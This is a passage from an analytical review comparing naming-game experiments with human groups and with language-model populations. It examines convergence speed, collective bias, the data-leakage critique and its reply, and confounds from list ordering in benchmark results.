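The two sets of results seem to conflict on sparse networks. None of the seven human groups on rings or random networks agreed on a name, while nearly all the populations simulated by Passaro and colleagues did. But the games were of very different lengths and also differed in several other ways.

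| Study | Players | Contacts per player | Names | Turns per player | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centola and Baronchelli | 24 or 48 people | 4 | ten listed in one group, otherwise unlimited | about 25 to 30 | no group-wide name |
| Mehdizadeh and Hilbert | 16 agents | 3 | 10 | about 200 | often several names left |
| Passaro and colleagues, regular network | 1,000 to 100,000 agents | 4 | 2 | up to 200,000 | nearly always one name |

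People may have needed more time to reach consensus. Centola and Baronchelli simulated the classic game with 48 agents for more rounds than their human players had played. The agents reached consensus by about round 180 on a random network but needed more than 1,000 rounds on a ring. Their only group of 48 people on a random network stopped before round 24. If the classic game is a good guide, that group had no realistic chance of reaching consensus.

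The classic game predicts that people on a random network would eventually agree, and researchers could test this. At 20 seconds per answer, 180 rounds would take at most an hour, not counting the time between rounds. A ring of 48 people would need more than five hours, which is probably too long to keep everyone playing.

Some language-model populations agreed fairly quickly, so time isn't the only difference. On the uneven network with hubs, 32 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always ended in consensus took a median of no more than about 21 population rounds, or 42 turns per agent. That is a little longer than the human games lasted. Those agents had only two words to choose from and often leaned towards one, whereas most of the people could type any name they liked.

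Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's populations are closer in size to the human groups and had ten names. On their clustered networks, agents with a memory of ten had settled into lasting divisions after about 24 turns each, roughly when the smaller human groups stopped. So a division that looks temporary in a short experiment may last, at least among agents with this kind of memory. The human experiment was too short to show whether the division it produced was temporary or lasting.

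None of these language-model studies used a ring like the one in the human experiments, so the human ring results have no direct counterpart. The human experiments' random network corresponds to the models' regular network, because both give each participant four randomly chosen contacts. Having few fixed contacts delayed agreement among both people and models, except for Llama 3.1.

Passaro and colleagues also found that a network can change which name wins and can make agreement possible, but they note that nobody has seen either effect in people. No human experiment so far could have shown the first effect, because researchers would need many groups on each network choosing between the same two names.

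### Many people and many copies

People in a human group have different memories, habits and favourite names, whereas a standard language-model run uses copies of one model. Neither experiment varied the diversity of its group, so diversity could explain any difference in the results.

Differences between individuals could matter most for whether populations settle on one name more often than another. Suppose that after two mismatches some people tend to pick M and others Q. In a group, these tendencies would partly cancel out. Copies of Llama 3.1 all favour M in that situation, so the population magnifies the preference instead. This would explain why language models might show a strong collective bias where people don't, but no one has tested it.

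Populations that combine different models are a step towards human variety. In experiments with seven families of models, Minegishi and colleagues found that the stronger model's name takes over. Their explanation is that every model tends to repeat the name most common in its memory, and larger models do so more firmly. Some players in a mixed population may therefore influence the outcome more than others, and among people the same might be true of anyone who sticks firmly to the majority name.

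### Do groups of people show collective bias?

As of October 2026, there seems to be no published test of this. Ashery and colleagues wrote in 2025 that collective bias appeared to be specific to language models and called for further tests on people. The abstract of a later talk, Baronchelli (2025), *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in human and LLM populations*, mentions collective bias only for language models, though the title might suggest that someone had run those tests.

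Existing experiments on people can't answer the question. In the replication by Priniski and colleagues, players who typed "Emily" matched their partner 65% of the time, compared with 60% for "Maddie" and "Taylor". This difference could reflect a shared preference for "Emily", but any name that happens to win in one group will have a high match rate there. With only six mixed groups and no limit on the names, chance could easily produce such differences.

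In *Experimental emergence of conventions in human dyads*, Mohan and Biro (2026) studied pairs of people who had to choose matching colours. The pairs developed arbitrary rankings of the colours, which they used to choose between any two on offer. When an experienced player got a new partner, the new pair formed a convention faster, but it didn't reproduce the experienced player's old ranking. Experiments on pairs can't show whether a larger group would develop a preference that its members lacked at the start.

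A proper test would first ask many people to choose between two names before any play, to check that they have no preference. Separate groups would then play the game with the same two names, and the researchers would count how often each name won. Six groups of 24 would be enough to detect a bias as strong as that of the Llama 3 models, since the same name would win in all six by chance only about 3% of the time. Those groups would need 144 people in total, fewer than a third of the number in the 2015 groups.

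Detecting a weaker bias would take many more participants. If one name won 65% of the time, as M did in the Claude runs, researchers would need about 85 groups, or 2,040 people, for an 80% chance of detecting the bias at the usual 5% significance level. A small human study that found no bias would therefore rule out only a strong one.

### Stand-ins for people

Ashery and colleagues study populations of language models in their own right, because such systems increasingly communicate with each other. They state that their work "does not treat LLMs as proxies for human participants". Some other researchers do use language models this way, to predict how people would behave in an experiment. Under Ashery and colleagues' approach, a difference from human behaviour is a finding about language models rather than a failed simulation.

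They do think the comparison matters for other uses of language models. If the models behaved exactly like people, researchers could use them to study how social norms hold up in a pandemic or a war. If collective bias is peculiar to language models, researchers would need to take extra care when using them this way. The similarities they report are qualitative. Populations of people and populations of language models both form conventions, and a large enough committed minority can overturn a convention in either.

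Forming a convention is weak evidence that an agent resembles a person, since classic agents that follow a few fixed rules do it too. Bin Tareaf's benchmark also compares language models with people in four other kinds of game, and the similarities mostly disappear as play continues. In one of these games, four players repeatedly decide how much of 20 points to put into a shared pot. Eight of eleven models passed his test for making first contributions close to people's, but none matched people's final level. He grades convention formation as robust, but none of his findings as transferable.

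Groups that include both people and language models would be a more direct test. Ashery and colleagues proposed them as a next step in 2025, first in the laboratory and eventually on social media. None of the naming games described so far mixes people and models in one group. The 2015 design would suit such an experiment because players see only their partner's answer and could not easily tell whether a person or a model had typed it. Researchers could vary the number of language models in a group of 24 to measure whether the models make people more likely to choose the names the models favour, and how many models that takes.

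## Do the agents negotiate a name, or do they already share one?

A population can agree on a name within a few rounds without negotiating it. The models' training data may have included descriptions of naming games, and the models may be reproducing the known result. Or, since the agents are usually copies of one model, they may all tend to produce the same name and match from the start.

Both explanations attribute agreement to the training text, but they predict different results. Knowledge of how people play in the experiment should help with any set of names. A shared favourite helps only if the pool contains a name the model tends to choose, and it should show in the agents' first choices, while their records are still empty.

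### Do the models know the game?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that the agents' agreement can be explained by data leakage, which occurs when researchers test a model on something that was already in its training text. Research on coordination games goes back decades, so an agent could recognise its situation and do what it has read that players do. To an observer, this would look the same as agents developing a convention themselves.

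To test whether models recognise the game, the researchers gave 14 models the description of it from Ashery and colleagues' prompt, without the history, and asked three questions, ten times each. They asked whether the setup resembled a known theory in social science, what the best move was after a success, and how the game would converge globally. GPT-4.1 classified the answers, and the researchers checked its classifications by hand. Most models recognised a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice. Many also predicted convergence, but less reliably.

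This shows that the models can identify the type of game, but not that they recall the experiment. In the example Barrie and Törnberg print, GPT-4.1 describes a repeated coordination game and, as they acknowledge, never mentions the naming game. The second answer doesn't require recall either, since anyone who reads that a match earns 100 points and a mismatch loses 50 could work out that a successful choice is worth repeating. The third question also presupposes that the game converges.

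Most of the models they asked did not play in the original experiment. Of the four that did, only Llama-3-70B-Instruct is on their list in the same version. Claude 3.5 Sonnet appears in a later version, and Llama-2-70b-Chat and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct don't appear at all. The training data of these four can't have included reports of the language-model experiment, because their training ended before the researchers ran it. It could have included descriptions of the classic game and the experiments on people.

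Barrie and Törnberg write in their abstract that the models "simply reproduce conventions they already encountered during pre-training". Their evidence supports a weaker claim, which they also make, that the models could be doing this and the published experiment can't rule it out.

### Does the simulation force agreement?

Barrie and Törnberg's second objection concerns the simulation's code. They point to a line that, after a match, cuts an agent's list of names down to the one that matched. They argue that if the code does this, it is trivial that the agent picks that name again.

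In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Ashery and colleagues defend this rule as a standard part of the naming game. Neither side explains how the rule fits with the published prompt, which offers the full list of names every time. The results suggest the rule didn't restrict agents' choices. Agents that could choose only the last matched name would never leave a consensus, yet Llama 3.1 populations that started on Q switched to M.

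Ashery and colleagues also argue that keeping a successful name can prevent a group from agreeing. If agents never give up a name once it has worked, some pairs will match on Q and others on M, and the population will stay divided. To reach consensus, some agents have to abandon a name that has earned them points.

Llama 3.1 agents do this readily, usually switching after a single mismatch even if the name they were using had just worked. In the critics' test, GPT-4.1 recommended staying with the first successful name for the rest of the game. These are different models, but the comparison shows that the strategy a model recommends may not be the one that produces agreement.

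### Could knowledge of the game tell an agent which name to pick?

A player can learn what to do in some games by reading about them. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. Published experiments report typical offers and refusals, which a model could copy. Ashery and colleagues mention in their reply that they tried this game informally in early 2024, and that most models said they had based their choices on the existing literature.

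Bin Tareaf found signs of such copying in the prisoner's dilemma, where each of two players can usually gain by betraying the other. People who play it repeatedly tend to betray more in the last round. He changed the payoffs so that cooperating was always better, which removed any reason to betray. Qwen3-32B never betrayed its partner in the first nine rounds, but did so in 32% of final rounds.

Agents in the naming game have much less to copy from earlier research. According to the literature, groups tend to agree, but no earlier study could have given an agent a reason to prefer M to Q. If all 24 agents knew the research perfectly and liked all ten letters equally, pairs would still match only one time in ten at the start.

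The models could have learned a method from published research, such as repeating a name after a match and copying the partner after a mismatch. The group could still arrive at its convention through play, because knowing a method in advance doesn't settle which name wins. In the classic game, a programmer gives the agents a complete method before they start, and the winning name still depends on their meetings.

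Leakage would matter more to a claim that models develop conventions for the same reasons as people. Barrie and Törnberg note that the problem also affects human subjects, citing research in which economics students were more likely than others to reach the outcomes theory predicts. But researchers can recruit people who haven't studied the game.

### Evidence from the agents' behaviour

For their reply, Ashery and colleagues asked eight models, five times each, whether they were playing against a single player or a whole population. The models always answered that it was a single player. Most research on the naming game involves populations, so the researchers take this as a sign that the models weren't drawing on that research. But the prompt describes a game with one partner, so a model could know the research and still answer from the prompt. The test does confirm that the agents had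 no reason to aim for agreement across a population.

They also point to the experiments in which committed minorities overturned a convention, which couldn't have happened if the agents were following a script that ended in one fixed convention. The reversals rule out a rigid script, but a learned habit of following one's partners would also produce them. Published experiments on people also report that minorities can overturn conventions, so a model's training data could have included this result.

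Llama 3.1 populations switched from Q to M unaided, which is better evidence that something other than the known outcome drives their choices. In the classic game, a population that has reached consensus never leaves it, and GPT-4.1 predicted the same for this game. A model reproducing that result would have stayed on Q. Only Llama 3.1 behaved this way.

Outside the games, Bin Tareaf asked twelve models to name each experiment from its instructions. Their answers did not predict any of the behaviour he measured. With only twelve models, he could easily have missed a modest relationship, and a model may use something it has read without being able to name it. Still, if the models agreed mainly because they recognised the game, those that recognised it would probably play differently from those that didn't.

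A cleaner test would use a game that can't be in the models' training data. Barrie and Törnberg suggest this but doubt that it is practical, because researchers would have to invent a new game that is still worth studying. They don't expect disguising the names to work, since a model could recognise the payoffs whatever the names look like. They also suggest examining a model's internal activity, or measuring how well it predicts the text of the prompt, which can indicate whether its training data included similar text. In their reply, Ashery and colleagues agree that it is hard to test conclusively whether a model follows the prompt or its prior knowledge.

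### Agreement from the first meeting

The evidence for a shared favourite comes mainly from Bin Tareaf's SILICA benchmark. Populations of six of its twelve models registered agreement at interaction 50, the earliest point his test allows, so they can't have had more than two mismatches by then.

He kept detailed records for five of the six. In all five, the agents matched in each of the first twenty interactions, always on the first name in the list.

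These agents must have shared an almost total preference for one name before they met, because they had very little interaction history to negotiate from. In twenty random interactions among 24 agents, about 20 agents get at least one turn, so about half of the 40 choices come from agents with empty records. For all twenty of those agents to have a 50% chance of picking the same name, each would have to choose it with a probability of about 97%.

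The setup could have produced this preference in two ways. Every agent saw the ten names in the same order, so a tendency to pick the first one would have been enough to create it. The program also replaced any answer it couldn't parse with the first name on the list. Bin Tareaf initially concluded that the models were retrieving a convention rather than forming one. After checking the transcripts, he realised that he hadn't separated a preference for a name from a preference for its position.

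### A different list for each agent

He therefore repeated the game with eight models, giving each agent its own random ordering of the names. This time he replaced unreadable answers with a random name instead of the first name.

| Model | Interactions to agreement, same list for all | Interactions to agreement, own list for each agent |
|---|---|---|
| Five of the six fastest models | 50 | 75 to 129 |
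| Gemma 2 9B | 130 | 250 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | no separate figure given | 14 to 24 times as many, in two of three runs |

Qwen2.5-7B failed to agree in its third run. According to Bin Tareaf, the other seven models still agreed every time but took longer, by a factor he gives as 1.5 to 2.5 in one place and 1.5 to 2.6 in another. The second range fits his figures better, since 129 is 2.58 times 50.

He also writes that shuffling made no difference to the speed of R1-Distill, the only one of his models trained to reason at length, so either R1-Distill is not among the eight or fewer than seven slowed down.

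The order of the list evidently accounted for some of the early speed, although he changed the treatment of unreadable answers at the same time. That change alone could have slowed a model that often gave unreadable answers. There were also apparently only three runs for each model.

The populations in the table that reached agreement still chose the same name as before, so position can't be the whole explanation. Bin Tareaf concludes that the agents share a preference for the name itself and also negotiate once they no longer have a common list.

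"Negotiate" may be too strong a word for what the agents do. If a population is counted as agreeing at interaction 75, its agents have mismatched at most twice since interaction 25, when each had taken only about two turns. Even with the slowest of the five fast models, mismatches had nearly stopped by about interaction 80, when agents had averaged between six and seven turns each.

A strong but incomplete preference would produce the same pattern. Suppose half of all first choices fall on one letter and the rest are spread evenly over the other nine. Only about 28% of the first meetings would match, so the agents would seem to start in disorder. But the favourite would be nine times as common as any other letter, so agents that adjusted to each other by copying their partners would almost certainly all settle on it soon.

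Tabulating agents' first choices from shuffled lists of names would show how strongly they already prefer one name. It would also help to run the game many times with each model. If the same name always wins, the agents mostly share it in advance, while different winners would mean that they settle on a name through their meetings.

### The letter A

The favourite was probably A. Shuffling the lists changed R1-Distill's winning name from A to E, which Bin Tareaf attributes to position. This suggests that A came first on the common list. If so, A was in the position that models tend to pick, and they tend to pick that letter anyway.

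The letter A also won every run that Ashery and colleagues did with the full alphabet, but their standard pool of ten letters excludes it. Leaving out A may be one reason their faster models took about 360 interactions to agree, while several of Bin Tareaf's took 75 to 129 with shuffled lists. The models and the tests for agreement also differ, so this comparison doesn't show that the pool is the cause.

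Ashery and colleagues had already shuffled the list for each agent at every interaction. This is a stricter control than giving each agent one fixed ordering, as Bin Tareaf seems to have done. An agent that always picks the first item will keep playing the same name if its list never changes, and its partners may start to copy it. Reshuffling the list every time makes that agent's choices random.

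Shuffling therefore rules out a shared list position as the cause of agreement in the 2025 experiment. It can't rule out a shared preference for a letter, because shuffling doesn't change which letter the agents prefer. But when the names were Q and M, the first choices of all four models split almost evenly, so only about half of their first meetings could have matched. First choices were also close to even with the random strings that the researchers chose for neutrality, and Llama 3 populations still agreed, so the agents in these games didn't start with a common name.

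The agents did share a way of responding to their records. Llama 3.1 agents that had failed to match twice leaned towards M, even when their record favoured neither name. This is a third possibility, between open negotiation and a favourite shared from the start. Agents start out divided and adjust to each other, but they settle on the same name every time because they all resolve ambiguous records in the same way. M won all 40 runs with Llama 3.1 but only 26 of 40 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose agents come closest to negotiating a name through play.

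In Saab and Abdallah's experiments, populations never reached consensus when agents had no record of their partners' choices, which is also evidence against the idea that all models bring a shared favourite to every game. Two of the models they tested, Qwen2.5 7B and 14B, are also in Bin Tareaf's study, where populations of each model agreed on a name in every baseline run. So whether agents need to learn from their partners depends on the names and how they are presented, as well as on the model.

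### Paying agents to disagree

Bin Tareaf also ran a version of the naming game that rewards mismatches instead of matches. This version is very easy to play well because, with ten names, agents that choose at random mismatch 90% of the time without coordinating or remembering anything.

He reports only that convention formation "is not reversed when the payoffs reward mismatching". If this means that populations still settled on one name, their agents were giving up points in nearly every meeting. He counts the result as a sign that convention formation is robust, but it also suggests that the agents did not agree in order to earn points. Agents would behave this way if they shared a favourite name or were reproducing a familiar result, but not if they were trying to earn points.

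The shared list may explain this result too. Nothing in his description suggests he shuffled the names in this version, and agents that always pick the first name would match regardless of the payoffs. Repeating the experiment with a separately shuffled list for each agent would show whether the agents respond to the reward.

Bin Tareaf also changed the size of the population and cut memory from five interactions to two, with ten runs per model for each change. He charts the effect of each change as a shade of colour, but his table gives only a range that combines these changes with changes to the persona and temperature. The four Qwen3 models and the two Qwen2.5 models formed a convention in every run, whatever he changed. Mistral 7B, Phi-3-mini and Llama 3.1 8B ranged from no conventions to a convention in every run, though for Llama the self-interested persona was enough to produce that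 range.

These figures give the share of runs that reached a convention but not how long it took, which would help separate the two explanations. A larger population should still register agreement at interaction 50 if agents match from the start, but should need more interactions if they have to learn from each other. In the Llama 3 populations of Ashery and colleagues, 200 agents took about as many population rounds as 24, and therefore roughly eight times as many interactions. This rules out only instant agreement, because a strong preference that spreads by copying would scale in the same way.

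### Two speeds for the classic game

Bin Tareaf concludes that his agents' way of agreeing is related to the human one but doesn't match it, partly because of their speed. Even with shuffled lists, they were between 2 and 28 times faster than his version of the classic game, which took a median of 2,076 interactions.

The classic game is much faster in the 2025 experiment, taking about as long as the models that settled within 360 interactions. Ashery and colleagues kept the usual speaker and listener but restricted the names agents could invent to the pool of ten. Bin Tareaf cites the 2006 game as his baseline, but his article doesn't list the rules he programmed.

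A difference in the supply of names can't explain the gap, because the earlier estimate of about 150 interactions already assumes that agents can invent unlimited names. The test for agreement can't explain it either.

The way agents choose could explain much more. In SILICA's naming game, both agents propose a name, and the two names have to be the same. Suppose that the baseline agents also play this way but otherwise keep the classic lists. The effect is easiest to see with two names, when an agent that has only A meets one that has both A and B:

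| Outcome | Speaker and listener | Both choose at once |
|---|---|---|
| Both end up with only A | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Both end up with A and B | 1/4 | 1/2 |

In the classic game, these meetings favour A, which is why a leading name tends to extend its lead. If both agents choose at once, the two outcomes are equally likely. The other kinds of meeting don't favour the leader either, so its lead drifts at random until one name disappears.

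For N agents and two names, a rough calculation gives an average of 2 ln 2 × N² interactions for this drift to end. That is about 800 for 24 agents, compared with about 240 from Foxall's formula for the ordinary two-name game. With ten names, matches are rarer and there are more rivals to eliminate, so it could plausibly take around 2,000. This calculation, which is in neither study, shows that one small change to the rules can make the classic game several times slower, but it doesn't prove that Bin Tareaf used simultaneous choices.

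The claim that language models agree 2 to 28 times faster than the classic game is unreliable until someone runs both versions with the same test. If the classic game needs 150 to 360 interactions, the models that took 75 to 129 were at most about five times faster and may have been barely faster. Qwen2.5-7B, which took roughly 1,000 interactions, would be slower.

A comparison with people avoids the problem. The same five models agreed about 2 to 3.5 times faster than the 2015 groups of 24 people with random mixing, although most of the people had to invent names and the tests for agreement differed.
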